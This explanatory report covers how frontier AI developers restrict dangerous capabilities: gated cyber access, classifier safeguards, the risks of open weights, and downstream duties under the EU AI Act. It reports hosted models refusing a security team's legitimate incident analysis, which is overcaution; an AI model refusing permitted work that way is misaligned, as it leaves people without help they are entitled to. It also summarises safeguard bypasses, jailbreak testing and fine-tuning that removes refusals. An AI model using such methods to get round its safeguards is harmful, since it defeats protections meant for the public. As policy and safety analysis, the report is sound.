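Anthropic denied access by default to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

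Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Participants were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to run simulated attacks on their own defences. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

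By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic gave more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

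| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

(The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for them straight away.)

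Nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. By convention, maintainers have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not passed. But this doesn't help outsiders check the partners' total of 10,000. The Firefox result doesn't resolve Schneier's doubt about other models either, because it compares Mythos only with an older Anthropic model. The UK AI Security Institute provides better evidence. It found that Mythos was the first model to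 complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, though these simulations test attacking more than finding flaws in real code.

Slow patching also limits the head start in practice. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It later set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Supporting maintainers was the right use for the credits, because finding more flaws doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed.

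In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. At least one rival took less time, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Defenders therefore had about five months from the start of Glasswing, in which they could fix much of what the model had found, but hardly all of it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detected such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists with the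 cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones.

This arrangement is more precise than a single list of trusted users. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help breaking into computers, so neither she nor anyone who steals her account gets it. The arrangement also has little effect on most users. Anthropic reported that over 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model.

But the arrangement depends heavily on the classifiers. In April, Anthropic considered a model of this kind too dangerous to release to the public, and in June it released a slightly newer one behind filters. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed strong enough safeguards. One week later it called its own safeguards robust enough for general release. It had moved staff onto the work in the preceding month,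 so it may have finished the safeguards that week.

The test results were good but not conclusive. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon bypassed the cyber safeguards. Anthropic replied that most of its models could have found the flaw the researchers found, and that they had therefore not reached any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch attackers before they use one widely, and has never claimed that such jailbreaks are impossible.

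Anthropic has kept the pairing in later versions, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same model. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered performance very little there. The page gives no comparable scores for cybersecurity or protein design, where Fable's safeguards would matter most.

### Who chooses the defenders

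Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had therefore reached at most one in several hundred of them, and probably far fewer.

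Starting with the largest suppliers is still sensible. The clinic will never qualify for Glasswing, but it benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in software it runs. It is protected only if someone installs the update, however. Nobody at Microsoft will check the code that the small software firm wrote for the clinic's assistant, but the firm can use a public model to check it. Business customers had used Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's scanning tool.

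Most countries were also left out. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it was working with the governments of the United States and its allies. Anthropic declined to name the new members, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A hospital in a country with no members can benefit from fixes to widely used software, but software used only by its own health service may go unchecked.

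Wider access requires identity checks that can work for thousands of applicants. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company expanded its verification scheme for security professionals from one level of access to three in October 2026. Anthropic lets business customers and developer platform users apply for any level, while people on ordinary paid plans can apply only for Defense Access. Reviewing code and fixing known flaws require no application. The engineer with the suspicious script can now apply for access, but she has to prove her identity and wait for an answer while the script may be stealing passwords.

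Checking a bank's identity tells the provider little about each of the bank's employees, and it doesn't reveal when someone is using a stolen password. The provider therefore needs to monitor even vetted users, which is a problem for firms that can't let outsiders store their data. Anthropic plans to let these firms keep the monitoring records on their own systems while Anthropic's software checks the records automatically.

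Providers' power to choose who gets access is harder to justify than the checks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent and data. A firm that Anthropic turns down has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had Mythos from the start. Providers can also choose who tests their models. ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

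An alternative is for someone other than the seller to decide who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes separate tiers for learning, for research and development, and for the most capable systems, with independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes defining them. Nobody has tried the scheme, and governments have their own interests, as OpenAI's objection to officials choosing the customers for GPT-5.6 showed. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least let rejected applicants complain to someone other than the seller. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the ideal home for large projects like Glasswing, but in October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into Anthropic's own verification programme.

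## Releasing weights that cannot be recalled

Classifiers, account checks and trusted-access programmes work because the provider runs the model on its own computers. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without these controls, and the provider can't get the copies back.

Even a limited release of weights can become a public one. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for it. By March people were sharing the weights over a peer-to-peer network, and Meta couldn't stop them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such restrictions are so hard to enforce that the weights may in effect be public. Meta openly published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

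### What the provider loses and others gain

A provider that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, close accounts or patch every copy. It can still ask download sites to remove the model, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. If thousands of products share one model, a flaw in that model stays in every product whose developer doesn't install the corrected version.

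Safeguards trained into the model may not last either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users, who can't alter weights, to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. But an expert team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download, so a safeguard can fail even if very few people are able to remove it. People who run an image model themselves can also leave out the hidden labels that mark its images as AI-generated.

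In return, other people can do things that hosted access doesn't allow. Researchers can examine the inside of the model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas providers regularly retire hosted models. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, for instance to simulate how people behave online, toxic remarks included. (Weights alone are not always enough. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source also needs the training data, which most providers of open weights don't publish.)

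When a model's weights are released, a hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep confidential records there. Small firms can build on a model they could not have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. But more competition among applications doesn't reduce the market power of the few companies that make AI chips.

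Local control can also matter in an emergency. When OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted commercial models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that those models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but they are the kind of error that classifiers make with security engineers.

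### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to estimate a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds compared with older tools such as web search as well as other models. They object that pointing to something harmful an open model can do, as critics of open weights often do, doesn't show how much harm the model adds. If an open model repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus, its marginal risk is small even though the subject is alarming.

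Their method has six steps. They applied it to the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them.
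3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for this. They also doubted that a hosted model would be much safer, because its provider would struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
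5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Defenders can add language models to their own tools, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

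They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in early 2024, but the assumptions in the last step now look doubtful. Claude Mythos found serious flaws in 2026 much faster than maintainers could patch them, and GPT-6 Astra built working attacks on a well-protected browser. Both are hosted models, so neither result shows that an open model has caused harm. But repeating the analysis for an open model as capable as Mythos would mean comparing it with a world in which only vetted organisations have that ability without safeguards. Publishing such a model would probably add substantial risk, at least until defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

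In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the same method to sexual images of real people made without their consent, and judged the marginal risk already considerable and the plausible defences difficult. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that takes skill. With an open image model fine-tuned on a particular person, a beginner can make them on a laptop or even a phone. Whether open weights are dangerous therefore depends on the threat, and people who argue about "cyber risk" or "misuse" in general may be talking about different threats.

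Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies and found that six left out at least part of the analysis. These omissions don't make the studies wrong, and some of Kapoor's co-authors work for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But a study can't show that a release increases risk if it doesn't describe the existing risk.

The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so the method alone isn't enough to decide whether to release the model. It also doesn't cover unforeseen threats. This gap is more serious for published weights than for a hosted model, because a provider that discovers a new threat can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

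### Who has to prove their case

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) favours withholding the most capable models and pursuing the aims of open source by other means. Kapoor and colleagues list its treatment of cyberattacks among the analyses they consider incomplete. But the two groups are partly answering different questions. Kapoor and colleagues assess the evidence about models that existed in early 2024, while the case for withholding concerns the most capable models, for which evidence may become available only after release.

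The main disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. If governments wait for proof of harm before restricting weights, that proof may come from a model that nobody can recall. Restricting weights without proof would deprive researchers and small firms of benefits they already have. Irreversibility is a good reason to ask more of publishers as models become more dangerous, but not to withhold a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

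In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was required to advise the President on whether to restrict the release of model weights, and it recommended monitoring instead. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time. But because released weights cannot be recalled, monitoring can only lead to restrictions on later models. To prevent a danger, officials would need to notice it before a developer releases the model that creates it.

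US policy has since become more favourable to open weights. According to Commey, who reviewed policy documents up to 24 July 2026, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models while calling for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. These controls may slow the training of foreign models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services likewise give its government no power over copies abroad. US federal review of new models remains voluntary, but the bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would make it compulsory before a first release, which is the only time when reviewing open weights could still prevent anything.

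Some developers give limited access to a model before publishing its weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access, including through an API, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, so it is partly a company's description of its own good practice. The sequence still makes sense, because the developer can withhold the weights if the earlier stages go badly.

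Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because hosted models have additional safeguards. They also want testers to assess what an attacker could turn the model into, since its behaviour on release day is little guide to that. But they allow lighter measures for models well below the frontier of hosted ones. Now that OpenAI has rated a hosted model Critical in cybersecurity, an open model could be well below that frontier and still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by advising developers to check regularly whether many small increases have added up to a large one.

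### OpenAI attacks its own open model

Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves with OpenAI's best training methods.

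The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model below the High threshold in both fields, and, in biology, also with leading open models.

| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
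|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions and practice at web research | 264 hacking-competition challenges, with a command line and web access |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse, except on simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | Not compared |

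The biology version improved mostly because it no longer refused and used the web better. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. The original model never refused these tasks, and the trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Most of its failures were ordinary, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably be detected.

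OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and published the weights.

Attacking the model before release is a much better test than counting how often it refuses, because refusal rates are weak evidence of what the model could do after someone has altered it. The comparison with other open models was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune them in the same way. As a result, it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added.

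Other gaps make the result less reassuring. The training dataset was small and included no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers used simple tools and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. OpenAI also tested the model with 2025 methods, but attackers can keep trying better ones on the same weights indefinitely.

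Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could reach the High threshold even if each added little risk. Suppose the threshold is 60 points on some test and the best open model scores 40. Five developers could each release a model 4 points better than the last, and each could truthfully call its marginal risk small. OpenAI therefore also assessed the model's absolute level of danger.

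### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the knowledge in the model. OpenAI also tried to keep some of the knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving several biology-related data sets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without these cuts to the biology data.

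O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data much more thoroughly. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, software flagged every document containing at least two terms connected with biological threats. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

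The filtered models had far less knowledge of the dangerous subjects than the unfiltered model and did about as well on tests of other knowledge. The researchers then attacked all the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with the best safeguards added after training. In earlier research, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge. This matters for the clinic's assistant, whose adapter might otherwise bring back dangerous abilities by accident.

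Filtered models lack the knowledge removed from their training data, but they could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one in the prompt. Circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. No defence worked against fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers point out that someone who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is less convincing for a beginner who finds the right paper but can't understand it.

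The experiment covers a narrow case. The models were small, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. The researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for facts, because a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in its training data, whereas it needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique.

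The attack was also cheap. It took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a million dollars for computing, 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues admit that running the attack for longer would cost very little, and they think the main obstacle is finding good text to train on. The collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That would stop most amateurs, but an attacker with OpenAI's imagined budget could probably pay it. Filtering therefore looks like a good defence against people with little money, but its value against a well-funded attacker remains unknown.

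### Who has to wait

Supporters of withholding weights usually say that it gains time. In a preprint, Commey asks who gains that time. Withholding could delay a volunteer who maintains open-source software longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service. The volunteer may have to wait for a public release, while the intelligence service may steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or build its own model.

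Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the provider's control, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. These are the main variables, with the illustrative values he chose:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>S</sub> | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model | 0.95 a year (average wait 1.05 years) |
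| λ<sub>D</sub> | The same rate for ordinary defenders | 0.70 a year (average wait 1.43 years) |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders get protection working | 2.5 a year (average 0.4 years) |
| τ | Length of the selected defenders' head start | Chosen by the developer |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later years count for less | 0.35 a year |

The model also has terms for how useful the capability is to each group (*q*), the benefits of open access, misuse by opportunists who would never get a substitute on their own, and losses from being unable to recall the weights.

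The first proposition concerns how long each group has the capability while the developer withholds the model. With later years discounted, that time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which is 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Withholding therefore gives the adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 years, or two months. They have an advantage whenever λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>.

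The second shows who gains most from immediate release. After *t* years of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Release gives the capability to everyone in the group, so it adds *q*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> to the group's expected capability at that date. If *q* is 1 for every group and *t* is one year, release adds 0.39 for adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and nearly 1 for opportunists, who have almost no other route to the capability. Opportunists therefore gain most from open weights in this example, and the case for release depends heavily on how much harm they would do.

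If λ<sub>S</sub> is instead 0.2 and λ<sub>D</sub> is 1.5, release in this example adds more for the adversaries (0.82) than for the defenders (0.22).

In a simplified version of the model, release becomes more attractive relative to control as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, and it may become the better choice above a certain speed. That speed is lower if many independent defenders produce much more protection than a selected few. But if opportunists or irreversible losses do enough damage, release never becomes the better choice, however fast the adversaries are.

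The last proposition gives the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

With the values in the table and a head start of one year, P is about 70%.

This all depends on strong assumptions. Each group has the same chance of finding a substitute in every month it is still waiting, and whether one group finds a substitute has no effect on another group's chances. A group either has the capability or doesn't, and the developer keeps to the policy it announced.

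Commey tested 2,048 combinations of input values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, lasting control in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of values, lasting control came out best almost as often as publishing with safeguards (32.3% against 33.4%). Developers therefore can't use the model to choose among these options until somebody measures the inputs, and Commey lists six important ones that nobody has measured. The model does show that "withholding buys time" and "release helps defenders" are both claims about speed, which makes them testable.

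### How much time there is

Open models have been catching up with closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts them 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, but it relies on research from 2024 and 2025, including work by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute has a newer estimate, but only for cybersecurity. Commey reports that the institute found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months in the institute's tests from January to September 2025.

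Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run in one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates of the lag are limited because the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months applied to it, an open model with similar cybersecurity ability would appear between early August and early November. Mythos may have been an unusually large step, in which case open developers would need longer. But a defender who counted on having a year before such a model appeared would be taking a considerable risk.

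Commey stresses that a gap between release dates is not the same as the time an adversary needs to find a substitute. As a rough illustration, suppose adversaries take 5.5 months on average to find one, the middle of the institute's range, which makes λ<sub>S</sub> about 2.2. A selected defender with a six-month head start then has a 48% chance of having protection ready in time. An unlimited head start raises this only to 53%, because the adversaries usually find a substitute anyway. If the defender works twice as fast, the chance with a six-month head start rises to 68%. On these numbers, a provider should spend money on helping people fix their software before spending it on keeping the model private for longer.

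The illustration also shows a problem with treating the two groups' waits as independent, since an openly published substitute reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. Adversaries can gain an advantage only in the months before that, through theft, resold accounts or models of their own. The shorter the lag between closed models and open substitutes, the less time adversaries have to use that advantage, and the less the developer gains by withholding the weights.

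The cost of hardware can further delay amateur attackers and small defenders who want to run a released model themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. It recommends using at least 64 AI chips to run the model.

Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software maintainer can fix a flaw in two weeks and send the correction to millions of machines. Preparing for a new biological threat takes much longer, because it may require better screening of DNA orders, new vaccines or trained hospital staff. A short delay would therefore accomplish little, and an irreversible mistake could kill many people. If a model could give amateurs real help creating such a threat, its developer should keep the weights private until those defences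 exist. However, a developer can make that choice only for its own model, and the delay ends when any other developer publishes an equivalent.

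## Duties of those who build on the model

A provider that has published its model's weights can't control how anyone uses them, and a provider that hosts its model sees questions and answers but rarely what happens next. Neither the provider nor the clinic can judge alone whether the clinic's assistant is safe. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model, but not that patients will ask about missed tablets. The clinic knows its patients and its leaflets, but not whether the adapter's medical fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals.

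### What has to pass up and down the chain

The software firm needs to know what the model does badly, how the provider tested it and how to use it safely. In 2024 two American non-profits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, asked the US AI Safety Institute to advise providers on also disclosing how easily their safeguards break. Fine-tuning can weaken these safeguards, and so can ordinary prompting methods such as giving the model a few worked examples or asking it to reason step by step. An application developer could use these methods to improve the assistant's answers without suspecting that they affected its safety.

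Test results also need explaining, because a test that suits a general model can be a poor guide to a particular product. CDT and Data & Society give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy may be a fair measure of a model's ability to manipulate people, but it hardly matters in an app that sets reminders. It matters a great deal in the clinic's assistant, which shouldn't agree with a patient who hopes to skip a tablet.

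Those who build on the model also have to report failures to those who supplied it. If the assistant recommends a wrong dose, the software firm can correct its instructions, but the adapter or the provider has to find out whether the fault lies in the weights and affects other products. To do so, they need the question, the answer, the model version and the firm's instructions. They also need to know about misuse and what people use the model for. A provider that hosts the model already has the questions and answers, though it can read an answer about a dose without learning that a child took it. If the provider published the weights for others to run, it gets only the information they choose to send.

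Privacy makes this harder. The clinic can't simply forward patients' conversations, and if it strips out ages and illnesses, it may remove the facts that explain the error.

### The 2024 guidance for the rest of the chain

Partnership on AI wrote its 2023 guidance for providers. In April 2024 Partnership on AI and the code-sharing platform GitHub brought together 50 experts to discuss what everyone else should do when a model's weights are public. Srikumar and colleagues drew 15 measures from the workshop: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Partnership on AI repeated them that November in its checklist for open models, which names lead and supporting actors for each measure. The downstream actors have these main tasks:

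- Adapters build safeguards suited to their particular use. In a supporting role, they filter their own training data, test the adapted model and try to preserve the provider's safeguards.
- Hosting services review complaints about the models they host, check whether the documentation is complete and remove models that break their rules. If they also run models for users, they monitor that use.
- Application developers add filters for their product, tell people when content comes from AI, watch for misuse, offer a way to report problems and act against users who break the terms.

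Providers still lead, alone or jointly, on 12 of the 15 measures. Application developers lead on six, hosting services on five and adapters on only one, which seems too few for the people who change the weights. Srikumar and colleagues say, though, that policymakers may need to look more closely at adapters as that part of the industry matures.

Hosting services could go further and review a model's documentation before anyone can download it. But developers often upload many versions in quick succession, and some build their models in public from the start. Advance review could also turn the host from a neutral platform into a publisher, which raises legal concerns.

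Open models shift duties downstream because the power to refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts passes to whoever runs a copy. A hosting service that runs the model can monitor requests much as the original provider could. If the service only offers downloads, it can do little more than remove the listing or make it harder to find. When a clinic runs the model on its own machines, only the clinic and its software firm can monitor how it is used.

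Much of the downstream work is necessary whether the model's weights are open or a company hosts it. Partnership on AI thinks that openness probably adds little to the risk of toxic or biased answers in finished products, so the clinic's assistant needs its own filters even if a large company hosts the model. With open weights, however, nobody upstream can catch what the software firm misses. A small firm may also lack the money and staff for monitoring, as the checklist acknowledges, so some duties fall to the people least able to carry them out.

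### Policies, licences, removals and contracts

Four instruments can turn such advice into obligations. An acceptable use policy lists what users may not do with a service. A responsible AI licence lets people use a model's weights but prohibits harmful applications. A hosting platform can remove a model, and companies can write duties into their contracts with each other.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Usual penalty | Main gap |
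|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The company running the service | Warning, suspension, closed account | Somebody running a private copy has no account to close |
| Responsible AI licence | The rights holder or its agent | Legal action | The rights holder has to discover the breach and pay for the case |
| Removal from a platform | The platform | The model disappears or becomes harder to find | Copies already downloaded still work |
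| Contract | The companies that signed it | Damages, end of the contract | It doesn't bind anyone further along the chain |

Platform enforcement relies on user logins, so it works better against people who upload harmful models than against those who download them. Licences can also be hard to interpret, because their terms can be vague or conflict with one another. Partnership on AI suggests that platforms publish a list of licences that are clear enough to act on when a rights holder requests a removal. Strict licences could also drive users towards models with fewer restrictions, which would reduce use of, and investment in, the most carefully built models.

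Contracts are more precise, since the clinic can require the software firm to report model changes and fix dangerous answers within a day. But a small firm usually has to accept a large provider's standard terms. If those terms don't require the provider to announce model changes, the firm can't reliably promise to report them to the clinic.

Srikumar and colleagues expect responsible AI licences to have limited practical effect. They base this on informed judgement rather than data on breaches and penalties, though the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights supports their view. Companies that host models have much stronger powers, but outsiders can't tell how often they use them unless the companies publish figures. Partnership on AI asks providers, hosting services and application developers to report regularly on violations and the action they took, but organisations outside a leading group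 have been slow to share this information.

### What EU law makes providers hand over

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of what otherwise depends on goodwill. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of a system built on it. In the example, the software firm would usually be the system provider and the clinic the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system.

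Article 53 and Annex XII of the Act cover what a model provider must give to companies that build systems on its model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
- technical details, including its architecture, its number of parameters and the inputs and outputs it handles
- what a developer needs to integrate it, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools
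- the type and origin of the data used to train, validate and test it, and how the provider selected that data.

The provider must supply this without being asked and keep it up to date. It is meant to let the software firm understand the model's abilities and limits, but the list doesn't mention test results or how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Evaluation results go in a separate file that the provider keeps for the authorities. A regulator can therefore obtain safety test results that the software firm has never seen, even though the firm decides whether to use the model with patients.

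Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the downstream documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The reasoning is that these providers have already published the weights, the architecture and usage information. Yet developers who build on open models do more of the safety work, and they can't learn from the weights alone what the provider found in its tests.

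The exemption depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it allows only research, bans redistribution or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Many prominent open-weight models have had such restrictions. A licence may include proportionate safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk, so a responsible AI licence can qualify if its prohibitions are narrow. But another paragraph of the guidelines seems to allow hardly any restrictions except on attribution and on the terms for sharing copies, so the boundary is unclear.

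These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When a builder becomes the provider

Other duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties for a system it didn't build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

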